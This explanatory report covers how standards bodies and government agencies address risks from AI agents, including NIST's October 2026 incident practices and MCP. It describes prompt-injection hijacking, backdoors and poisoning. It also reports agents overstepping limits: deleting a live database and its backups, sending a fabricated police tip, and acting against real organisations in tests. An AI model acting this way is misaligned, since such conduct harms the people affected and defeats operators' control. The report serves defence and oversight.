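# Industry participation in AI safety standards bodies and the early detection of risks from AI agents

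## What is a voluntary AI standard, and which risks do AI agents add?

A voluntary AI standard is an agreed written specification or practice for building, testing or running AI systems that no law requires anyone to follow. International standards bodies, government agencies and groups of companies publish them. Many of these bodies now work on AI agents, which use tools such as a browser, email or code to carry out tasks, whereas a simple chatbot only produces text. Companies that build or use agents send staff to the committees, partly to influence the standards and partly to hear about new risks before they appear in their own systems.

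"Standard" also has a narrower meaning. In the definition that HZN, the Croatian standards institute, publishes, a standard is a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for "common and repeated use". Following it is optional. In World Trade Organization law, mandatory requirements are called "technical regulations" (Jean Monnet Program teaching materials, 2025). People in the field call much of the material on agents a standard, but it isn't one in the narrow sense because no recognised body has approved it.

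A standards committee can agree on how to describe a risk, but it can't settle which risks are acceptable. That is a political decision that depends on the country and the context, as the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, points out.

### Four kinds of standard

A management-system standard concerns the organisation rather than the product. The main example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001. It requires a company to assign roles, run a risk process and keep improving both at each stage of development, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A company can meet all of these requirements and still release a bad model, but someone there should at least have been responsible for noticing the problem.

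A technical protocol fixes how systems exchange messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, gives AI models a common way to reach outside tools and data. In 2025 ITU still classed MCP as an ad hoc specification outside the remit of any formal standards organisation, but Amazon opened an MCP server to advertisers in early 2026. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), the server presents each available function to the agent as a tool, describes its inputs and outputs, and translates ordinary language into structured calls to Amazon's advertising software. A protocol like this settles how an agent connects to a tool, but not whether the company should let it connect.

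Test methods set out a repeatable way to measure something. In medicine, for example, they help establish how accurate a device must be before doctors can safely use it. An AI example is ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report (TR) on evaluating the robustness of neural networks, which is roughly how well their outputs hold up when the inputs change. Its entry in Genorma's online catalogue, *standards on artificial intelligence*, describes background on existing methods and does not mention a pass mark.

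The loosest kind of voluntary AI standard is a list of known risks or recommended practices. Examples include MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and the lists maintained by OWASP, a software-security non-profit. Companies and researchers cited both when they advised NIST, the US standards agency, on agent security in March 2026, according to the summary in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Such lists often come first. While a technology is new, most of the effort goes into documenting uses and good practices, which later form the basis for rules and standards, according to *Technical Standards*, a guide from the Australian policy institute ASPI.

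### Who writes them

A formal standards body issues standards through a recognised consensus procedure. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) and ITU work worldwide, and CEN-CENELEC works in Europe. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, and only they vote. A company's engineer can help write the text, but the company itself cannot vote.

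In a government-led group, a public agency convenes the participants and decides what to publish. NIST runs one through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence.) In October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. Members of an industry task group at NIST gave feedback, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports, but the document belongs to the agencies. NIST does not control what happens to such texts afterwards. NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards describes the federal government as one participant among many in a system that the private sector leads.

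An industry consortium is a member organisation, usually funded by companies, that publishes standards outside the formal bodies. One example is IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical specifications for online advertising and announced a roadmap of standards for agents in January 2026. The formal bodies ISO and IEC admit non-profit consortia as "liaisons", which can comment on drafts and supply experts but cannot vote. One category of liaison can also propose new standards.

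### How a formal standard comes about

A company that wanted an international standard for the records AI agents keep of their actions would have to follow the process in the Directives of ISO/IEC (2026), a single rulebook for both organisations. ISO (2026) scheduled the Directives to enter into force on 5 October 2026.

The company cannot file the proposal itself, so it has to persuade somebody who can, such as its national standards body or a consortium with the right kind of liaison. If the subject is still immature, the committee can first study it as a "preliminary work item" for up to 24 months. The formal proposal then goes to a ballot of the committee's participating members, which are the national bodies that have signed up for active work. The ballot normally lasts 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the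 committee, must name experts who will do the work. The committee does not count a "no" vote without a stated reason.

A working group of those experts then writes a working draft. According to ISO, they sit as independent experts, not as national delegates. A company's engineer probably has the most influence on the wording at this stage. If the market needs something sooner, the committee can publish the working draft as a specification of lower status.

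The committee draft then goes to the participating and observing members, who have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment and may go through several drafts before its chair judges that the members have reached consensus. The ISO/IEC rules define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must hear objections, but it doesn't need unanimity.

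The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies, including those that took no part in the drafting, for a 12-week vote. They also circulate it in their own countries, so outsiders can often comment. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. If nobody has asked for technical changes, the standard is published. Otherwise the committee prepares a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two tests. It can no longer make technical changes at that stage, so any remaining comments wait until the next review. A project that has not reached this final stage after 36 months normally lapses. Standards bodies generally review their published standards at least every five years, though AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*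 predicts that AI standards will need review more often.

### Checking, certification and what "voluntary" means

Conformity assessment means checking whether someone has met a standard. A company can do this itself, or a customer or independent auditor can do it. If an auditor confirms the result in a certificate, that is called certification. The rules for auditors who certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 are in a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which builds on the general requirements for certification bodies, according to OIML's *International Standards on AI*. A 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, not the behaviour of any particular agent. Companies usually can't be certified against a list of known risks, because a list doesn't set requirements to meet.

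The term "voluntary" covers a wide range, starting with plain advice that a company can ignore. The US practices of October 2026 are advice of this kind, and the agencies expressly say that they are not legal guidance. But *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, predicts that the practices will become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. This forecast should carry some weight because it comes from a practicing lawyer who also contributes to NIST's consortium, but it is not a court ruling.

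A large customer may demand a certificate of compliance with a standard before it signs a contract. No law compels the supplier to get one, but without it the supplier loses the sale. Governments can also give a standard legal weight by referring to it in their rules instead of writing the technical detail themselves. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, favours this approach in its *AI governance and standards* (2025). The European Union does this through harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law that the standard covers. A company can comply in other ways, but then it has to show that its way is good enough.

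### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited human direction. In a typical design, ordinary software gives a language model a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use one of them, such as a mailbox search. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then outputs its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The person who set the goal may see none of these steps.

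In February 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published recommended practices for agents that define six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a human has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. For the top two levels, they recommend emergency shutdown, full activity logs and managed permissions, according to PPC Land's summary. They also argue that older AI guidance focuses too much on the model, when much of the danger depends on what the model is connected to.

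### The risks that agents add

An agentic risk arises because an AI system acts, holds permissions or works with other agents, rather than only producing text. Agents also have the weaknesses of ordinary software. When NIST asked industry for advice in January 2026, it named hijacking, backdoors and data poisoning among the risks of agents (Collins, 2026, *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*). A backdoor is a hidden trigger in a model, and data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from.

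Hijacking often takes the form of prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions in material the agent will read so that the agent follows them. For example, an agent that sorts a company's e-mail might open a message containing an instruction to forward confidential files. A chatbot might only give a strange answer in response, but an agent with access to the files can send them.

The harm an agent's failure causes depends largely on the agent's permissions. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, found a mismatch in its login details during a routine task and responded by deleting a live database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that PocketOS's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. That is one party's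 explanation, but it fits the standard remedy, "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

The PocketOS case also shows the risk of mistaken or irreversible actions. If a chatbot recommends deleting the wrong database, a person may notice the mistake before acting on it, but an agent may delete the database before anyone looks. Some actions, such as paying a stranger or deleting the only backup, are very hard to reverse.

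It can also be unclear who took an action. If an agent works under an employee's login, the log will attribute the agent's actions to the employee. Several firms may also be involved in a single action (one supplied the model, another the tools, and a third runs the service), and their contracts may not specify who must report or fix a failure. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 asked for tighter control of the accounts and credentials that agents use, and for contract terms on vendors' duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

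When agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the others. For example, one agent might invent a figure, a second might put it in a report, and a third might place an order based on that report. The Berkeley researchers warn that malicious instructions can also spread from agent to agent, much like a computer worm, and that an agent that passed its tests alone may still contribute to harm in a group.

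Finally, an agent may take actions outside its task that nobody told it to take. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts this among roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation that four AI developers published between July and October 2026. The US practices of October 2026 call the serious cases "control incidents", meaning events in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. An event that could foreseeably have become a control incident, but did not, is a near miss.

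### Attacker-caused and agent-caused failures

These risks include attacker-caused and agent-caused failures. In an attacker-caused failure, a hostile person starts the harmful action through prompt injection, a backdoor or poisoned data, or by using an agent as a tool for a crime. In an agent-caused failure, the agent makes a mistake within its task or acts outside it, without an attacker's involvement. Excessive permissions and unclear identity make both kinds of failure worse, but they are not really causes of either.

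The US agencies make a similar distinction with the word "uninstructed". An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so what an agent does because of a prompt injection is "instructed" and is not in itself a control incident. According to the National Law Review, this is because a cybersecurity incident targets any computer system or the information on it, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The two can overlap, for instance when an agent departs from its task and breaks into another company's computers.

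The distinction affects both defences and incident reporting. Filtering what an agent reads may stop an injected instruction, but it does nothing about an agent that goes wrong without one. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST has since said that it may split its revised guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That split would not exactly match the distinction here, because it would put a criminal's misuse of an agent in the same part as an agent's malfunction.

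In the TechRadar article, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls the October definition's exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, and cybersecurity guidance already deals with attackers, so the exclusion seems defensible for a document about agents that go wrong without being attacked. A harder problem is that, for at least the first few hours of an incident, a company may not know which kind of failure it has. Participants in NIST's May workshop said that conventional monitoring may miss both prompt injections and unauthorised actions by an agent, and that an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce what happened.

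## What are the formal and government-led bodies writing about AI agents?

The formal standards bodies have published little specific to AI agents. Most of the new guidance in 2026 came from government agencies, above all NIST, probably in part because they work faster. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 and, with two other agencies, published ten practices for agent incidents five months later. A project at ISO or IEC can take three years. However, the agencies' guidance has a lower status than formal standards, and the companies that comment on it have no vote.

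### ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), whose members are national standards bodies. A company that wants to influence these standards usually joins the committee in its country that follows SC 42's work. That national committee nominates experts and decides the country's vote.

As early as 2022, SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defined an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This definition covers both a robot vacuum cleaner and a language model with access to a mailbox, so it doesn't do much to help a company decide which of its products need extra controls.

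The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023, before companies used language-model agents widely. It covers any AI system that an organisation develops, provides or uses, so a certified company must assess the risks and impacts of its agents. The standard's annex also lists controls such as monitoring, event logs and the division of responsibilities between suppliers and customers. But the standard leaves the company to decide which permissions an agent may hold, when a person must approve an action, and how to test an agent before connecting it to a payment system.

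Writing high-level management and process standards for well-established problems may be the right job for a formal body. ITU's 2025 report on AI governance, citing a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this "trailing-edge" work and describes it as an alternative to codifying every frontier risk. ISO/IEC 42001 fits that description well, but standards for agents would not, because the problems agents pose are not well established yet.

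### The European bodies

CEN-CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, also consists of national standards bodies, and companies take part through their own country's committee. Its main task is to write harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, and that work has run late. JTC 21 has organised the work around the Act's requirements, such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, rather than around kinds of technology, so an agent that screens job applicants would fall under the same standards as a much simpler screening program. The committee therefore doesn't have to write new standards for each new product, but companies must work out for themselves what "human oversight" means for software that takes hundreds of steps an hour.

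ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, lets companies join directly as members. In 2025 its committee on securing AI published TS 104 223, a set of baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, based on a British code of practice. The requirements cover agents, since agents are AI systems, but they deal mainly with attackers and so are less helpful when an agent goes wrong without being attacked.

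### IEEE and ITU

IEEE is a professional association of engineers that also publishes standards. Individuals can join many of its working groups, and some projects take companies as members instead. One project, P3394, concerns an interface through which agents built on large language models can communicate with each other, with other software and with people. (A "P" in IEEE's numbering marks a draft project rather than a finished standard.)

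ITU's members are countries, but companies and universities can pay to join its standards work. ITU's 2025 report listed three things that no formal standard yet specified: how agents communicate with each other, how they connect securely to tools, and what limits apply to agents that modify themselves. It named MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, as early prototypes. (The report credits A2A to Microsoft, but Google launched it.) It also proposed that ITU, ISO and IEC set up a joint "focus group" to prepare for standards by developing a reference architecture, a taxonomy of risks and a framework for testing agents in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). ITU had already used focus groups for health and disaster management.

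Agent identity is one example of how much preparation the subject needs. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* summarises a 2025 session where participants discussed how to establish who an agent is, whom it acts for and whether that person authorised it. One proposal was to give each agent a cryptographic credential that links it to its issuer and to the person or company it represents. Participants pointed out that people would trust the credential only as much as they trust its issuer.

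Participants also wanted to replace password sharing with permissions that have a defined scope and can be revoked by the owner. That gets harder when an agent passes part of its task to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third. Participants thought each step in such a chain should leave a cryptographic trace. Some called for a decentralised registry of "agent cards" stating what an agent can do and where it comes from. Others warned against a single solution, because a company can check its own agents much more easily than a website can check a stranger's.

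ITU's list of missing standards seems to have remained mostly accurate in early 2026. Protocols such as MCP gained users, but they did so outside the formal bodies. In February 2026, NIST still warned that developers might face a "fragmented ecosystem" if agents could not work reliably with each other and with other digital resources. NIST's plan shows that the US government wants open-source communities to develop the protocols, so a formal standard may not come soon.

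### The American project on frontier AI risks

In June 2026 the US standards committee INCITS invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help develop a new standard on the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard is titled *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI* (ANSI, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, accredits INCITS and represents the United States at ISO.

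The project covers the whole process of managing risks to public safety and security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Agents are not its stated subject, but the chair of INCITS's AI committee, Rohit Israni, mentioned "increasingly autonomous and capable systems" when he explained why the framework was needed. A company that only uses agents for customer service would probably find little in it, but it could matter a great deal to a frontier developer, since the same INCITS committee prepares the US position in SC 42 and could later propose the framework as an international standard.

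Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier AI developers, endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement. He was also due to moderate a session on it in July with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. In June, the project's number still had a placeholder for the year of publication.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

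NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, led by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. Its acting director, Austin Mayron, told a panel the week of the launch that the 2025 name change signalled a shift from safety principles towards standards and innovation, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026). He called the centre industry's "front door" to the US government and stressed that NIST has never been a regulator.

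The initiative has three parts, or "pillars":

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on. It also works to keep the United States in a leading position at the international standards bodies.
- **Open-source protocols.** NIST asks developers what prevents agents from working together. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, pays for the development and security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.
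- **Research.** NIST studies how to authenticate agents and give them identities. It also develops security evaluations, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says will inform protocol development and help consumers compare products.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes unreliable agents mostly as an obstacle to adoption, and it lists "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among the goals. Safety is one of the initiative's aims, but not the main one. A company that takes part can still learn about risks, because customers won't adopt agents they don't trust. However, many of the meetings will probably be about sales and compatibility.

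Three consultations came with the initiative, and none of them required membership of anything.

The request for information on agent security had opened in January and closed on 9 March. It drew the filings from Anthropic, Microsoft and others on gaps in federal definitions of an incident. Although the request set no requirements, the developers of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a software package for controlling agents, assessed their product against it. Microsoft's *NIST RFI* maps the toolkit's functions, such as agent identity, policy enforcement and behavioural monitoring, to the request, and states that this is a self-assessment and not a certification. Companies may assess themselves this way when they want a standard to cite and none exists.

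The second consultation was on a concept paper from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory about agents' identity and authorisation, with comments due by 2 April. The paper raised much the same questions as ITU's session about how to identify an agent and who authorised it to act. Industry still considered these questions open afterwards, and participants raised them again at NIST's May workshop.

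For the third, NIST announced listening sessions from April onwards on what holds back adoption in particular sectors. Mayron named health care, education and finance, and suggested that one result could be a benchmark for how well agents handle personal information in regulated industries. At the same event, Caroline Louveaux of Mastercard said the company wants to verify that an agent is legitimate, protect payment credentials, confirm that the customer intended the purchase, and keep records that can settle a dispute. Confirming the customer's intent is specific to agents that buy things, and a committee of security engineers might not have thought of it.

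### The consortium and its map of tool use

NIST's consortium offers closer involvement than a public consultation. Organisations, including companies, universities and non-profits, join by signing a research agreement with NIST. They work in task groups and comment on drafts before publication.

An early result for agents was a taxonomy of the tools they use, which NIST says the consortium's expertise shaped. One part sorts agents by whether they can change things or only read them, and by whether they work in an environment that their operator trusts. The table gives NIST's examples in plainer words.

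| | Read only | Limited ability to change things | Full ability to change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted environment** | Looks up a company's documents to answer a question | Operates one particular application | Writes code in a trusted repository |
| **Untrusted environment** | Does research on the open web | Uses a web browser | Operates a whole computer |

The two questions matter most together. A research agent on the open web may well read a malicious instruction, but if it can only read, it has few ways to carry the instruction out. A coding agent in a trusted repository can do a lot of damage by mistake, but it is less likely to encounter text written by an attacker. An agent that operates a whole computer and also visits unfamiliar websites is exposed to malicious instructions and can do a lot of damage. A company could sort its own agents this way in an afternoon.

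### How the October 2026 practices came about

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten practices that are the clearest example so far of industry input into government guidance on agents.

The work began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's workshop, quotes the plan's instruction to add AI to "existing incident response doctrine" in the public and private sectors. The plan assigned this task to NIST, in partnership with the AI and cybersecurity industries.

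NIST held the workshop on 14 May 2026. It had invited AI developers, service providers, incident responders, operators of critical infrastructure, academics and officials, and ExecutiveGov reports that more than 400 people took part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, contributed slides that NIST published. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes two activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about an event that meets certain criteria. The October practices provide for both, but that doesn't prove that the Forum shaped them, since the distinction is familiar from cybersecurity.

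CAISSI then developed the document with NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA. They drew on NIST's existing guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61, and on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models. The industry members who gave feedback belong to Task Group 8 of NIST's consortium. The group deals with the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, and NIST intends it for organisations that develop or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. These companies' agents caused the incidents of summer 2026, and the companies probably know more than anyone else about what happened. They would also have to follow the practices, so they had a reason to prefer lenient ones, though the agencies had the final say.

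The dates are a little confusing. According to MeriTalk, NIST's November report on the workshop lists convening Task Group 8 as a future plan. But the report also describes a separate document of voluntary principles on agents' unintended actions as still to come, which sounds very much like the October practices. NIST probably wrote this part of the report before October.

### What the practices contain

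The agencies sorted the ten practices into five stages: preparation (two practices), detection (two), response (two), recovery (one) and reporting (three). In the preparation stage, an organisation assesses the risks of a training run or evaluation, and its senior leadership decides whether to start. To detect problems, it defines what each agent is supposed to do and watches for anything else. In the response stage, it stops the activity and preserves the evidence. Before it resumes the activity, it checks that its controls work and records which risks it has accepted.

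Most of this would be familiar to anyone who has handled a computer break-in, except the recommendation for incidents that happen while a model is still in training. The agencies want the organisation to recover in a way that doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later, since the model might learn from the clean-up.

The practices depend on the definitions of a control incident and a near miss. In a control incident, the limits that an agent compromises can be "explicit or implicit", according to the National Law Review. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up its list of suppliers, and the agent also pays an overdue invoice. Nobody had forbidden the payment, but it wasn't part of the task. If the sum were large, this would probably be a control incident. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' own examples include unauthorised financial transactions,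 unauthorised messages to outsiders and the misuse of physical equipment.

If the company's bank had blocked the agent's payment, the event might count as a near miss, which requires only a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Both definitions leave a lot to judgement. Two honest companies could interpret "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" differently, and a company that would rather not report an event could decide that it met neither definition.

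### Voluntary reports

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. First, an organisation should inform anyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not the agent's final target, and share a timeline and transcripts with their incident responders. Second, it should notify the government, starting with any reports required by law, such as some cybersecurity reports to CISA. The agencies also ask it to report control incidents and near misses voluntarily to CAISSI and NSA. Third, it should tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", a phrase The Vanguard USA attributes to the document's final practice.

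The voluntary reports are supposed to describe what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it compromised. A conventional report might record that someone copied a file from a server. Another developer would learn more from reading that the agent hit an obstacle in its task and looked for a way around it.

Companies may hesitate to write that down. The National Law Review article notes that the document doesn't address legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. It advises companies to carry out investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is normal legal advice, but following it could make the reports shorter and less frank. Because reporting is voluntary, CAISSI and NSA also won't know how many incidents go unreported.

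### Who the practices are for

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. CISA specifically mentions agents that are not yet on the market and have "reduced safeguards", because developers often remove safeguards to test what a model can do.

The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar objects that this leaves out the victims. By his account, about half of the incidents that developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He is right that the practices are not addressed to victims, though they do call for developers to notify the people they have harmed. His other objection seems stronger. The document recommends that organisations monitor the model, the software around it, the host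 computer and the network, but in his reading it omits the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to act in other companies' systems. For a business that rents an agent from a supplier, records of those accounts and tokens may be the only ones it holds itself. Participants in the May workshop were also worried about these accounts.

According to MeriTalk, NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61 for AI, examine how its guide to computer logs should change, and set up a "community of interest" on AI incidents that would exchange lessons and run exercises. This community could suit companies that use agents but don't train them, since Task Group 8 is for the developers and evaluators of the most capable agents. As of November 2026, nearly all of this was still at the planning stage.

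### The UK institute's plan

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own plan on 12 October 2026, four days before the American practices came out. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work out better practices with developers and other partners. These could later inform formal technical standards, but AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

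Developers work with AISI through individual agreements rather than membership. Collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft appear in its list of publications. A small company that uses agents has no obvious way to join this group, though it can read what AISI publishes.

Earlier in 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This first-hand experience gives its advice some credibility, although its expertise did not prevent the incident.

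On the day AISI published its plan, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would work with a government department and the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to respond to and contain agent incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* also reports that AISI had resumed testing frontier models after the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing them. AISI learns about new risks largely from such tests, so a US decision to block access could also stop its early warnings.

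In December, AISI published its *Technical primer* (2026) on "monitorability", the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it works as intended. The primer explains how monitoring can catch mistakes and unauthorised actions in time for a person or an automatic safeguard to step in. It also warns that the effectiveness of many monitoring techniques is poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. This makes standards for monitoring harder to write, because a technique worth recommending now may be outdated in three years.

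### International guidance on evaluation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Companies can't join, but the network invites some to its meetings, and industry representatives attended those in San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026.

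The network completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers.

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, then choose existing tests that measure it. A test is no use for comparing top models if they all get nearly full marks, and a high score means little if the model saw the questions in training. They then set the procedure, including how to phrase the questions and grade the answers. If a language model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades. The network gives particular attention to "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Without it, an evaluator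 may conclude that a model can't do something when it only needed a better prompt.

The document leaves out agent evaluations, which raise further questions such as how reliably an agent repeats a result, how to design the software around the model and how to set up the sandbox. The network refers readers to NIST and to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for these. The document says its advice also applies to many agent evaluations, which is reasonable, since a badly defined goal spoils any test. But it also excludes adversarial testing, which a company needs to find out whether an agent can be hijacked, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as staying within its task. An evaluator who had only this guidance could measure how much a model knows about accounting, but couldn't tell a company whether the agent would pay invoices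 without being asked.

The omission was deliberate, and the network had signalled it in advance. In February 2026 AISI reported that members agreed on the need to test whole AI systems and not just models, but that there was no scientific consensus yet on how to do it. Some members had already practised testing agents in a joint exercise in 2025, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The Singapore institute has since written about how to build realistic test environments and how to assess the steps an agent took as well as the result. After the Seoul meeting the members planned to agree on further best practices, "with particular attention given to agentic capabilities", according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

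## Which bodies do companies run themselves, and what have they produced?

Companies have set up their own bodies to produce protocols, security guidance, tests and certificates for agents, and the largest developers also have a forum for exchanging information. These bodies can publish within months because they don't need ballots of national members. They differ widely in who funds them, who makes the decisions and who checks the results. An "industry standard" may have had a hundred outside contributors or may belong to a single start-up.

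### Protocols: the Agentic AI Foundation and MCP

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025. For its first projects, Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP); OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents; and the payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source agent.

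Companies pay for one of several tiers of membership in the Agentic AI Foundation, and universities, non-profits and public bodies can join as associates. In February 2026 the foundation reported 146 members and appointed David Nalley of Amazon Web Services to chair its governing board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The new members included JPMorgan Chase, American Express and Huawei, so the membership now includes some large users of agents as well as the companies that sell them. By October it had 305 members, including NIST as an associate. NIST's membership fits the US government's plan to leave protocols to open-source communities.

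Each project's maintainers, the engineers who accept or reject changes, decide its technical direction, while the governing board handles the budget and admits new projects. Paying for membership therefore does not give a company control of the protocols. A company that wants to change MCP will probably have more influence by assigning a good engineer to it than by buying a higher tier of membership.

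Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 so that developers could write fewer connectors between AI applications and tools. Connecting five applications to ten tools may take fifty separate connectors, but with a shared protocol, developers need to adapt each application and each tool only once, for fifteen adaptations in total.

In MCP, a small program called a server connects each tool or data source to an AI application, as in Amazon's service for advertisers. The server sends the application a list of the available functions, which the application passes to the model. The application then carries requests and results between the model and the server.

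MCP standardises these messages, but it leaves most safety decisions to whoever builds or runs the application. Anyone can write a server, so companies have to decide which ones to trust. A server's author can label a function as read-only or destructive, but the label is only a hint, and a dishonest author could mislabel it. MCP's method for checking that an application has permission to use a remote server is optional. The specification also calls for users to consent before an agent uses a tool, but notes that the protocol can't enforce this. Two companies could therefore both implement MCP correctly even if one company's agent asks before every payment and the other's never does.

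### Why easy connection is not the same as safety

Suppose a company has an agent that can only search its internal documents. An employee might use MCP to add a web browser and a tool for sending e-mail in an afternoon. Each connection works as specified, but the agent can now read text written by an attacker, reach confidential files and send them to somebody outside the company. Testing the three connections for conformance to MCP would not reveal the danger, because it comes from their combination.

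Easier connection may even increase the risk, since companies will add more tools. But without a common protocol, every company would write its own connectors with its own mistakes, and security researchers would have to examine them one by one. A flaw in a shared protocol affects everyone who uses it, but the maintainers can fix it for everyone.

Safety standards depend on connection standards when a safeguard needs information that a protocol carries. To block an unauthorised payment, for example, a company's software must identify the agent making the request, the person it acts for and what that person allowed. If the protocol cannot reliably transmit these facts, a safety standard that requires the check is hard to meet.

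### Agent identity: the OpenID Foundation and the IETF

AAIF's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, said in October that members were asking how agents authenticate, how others can verify their actions and who is accountable for them. NIST and ITU have raised much the same questions. Some of the answers will probably come from two older bodies that maintain the standards behind ordinary logins.

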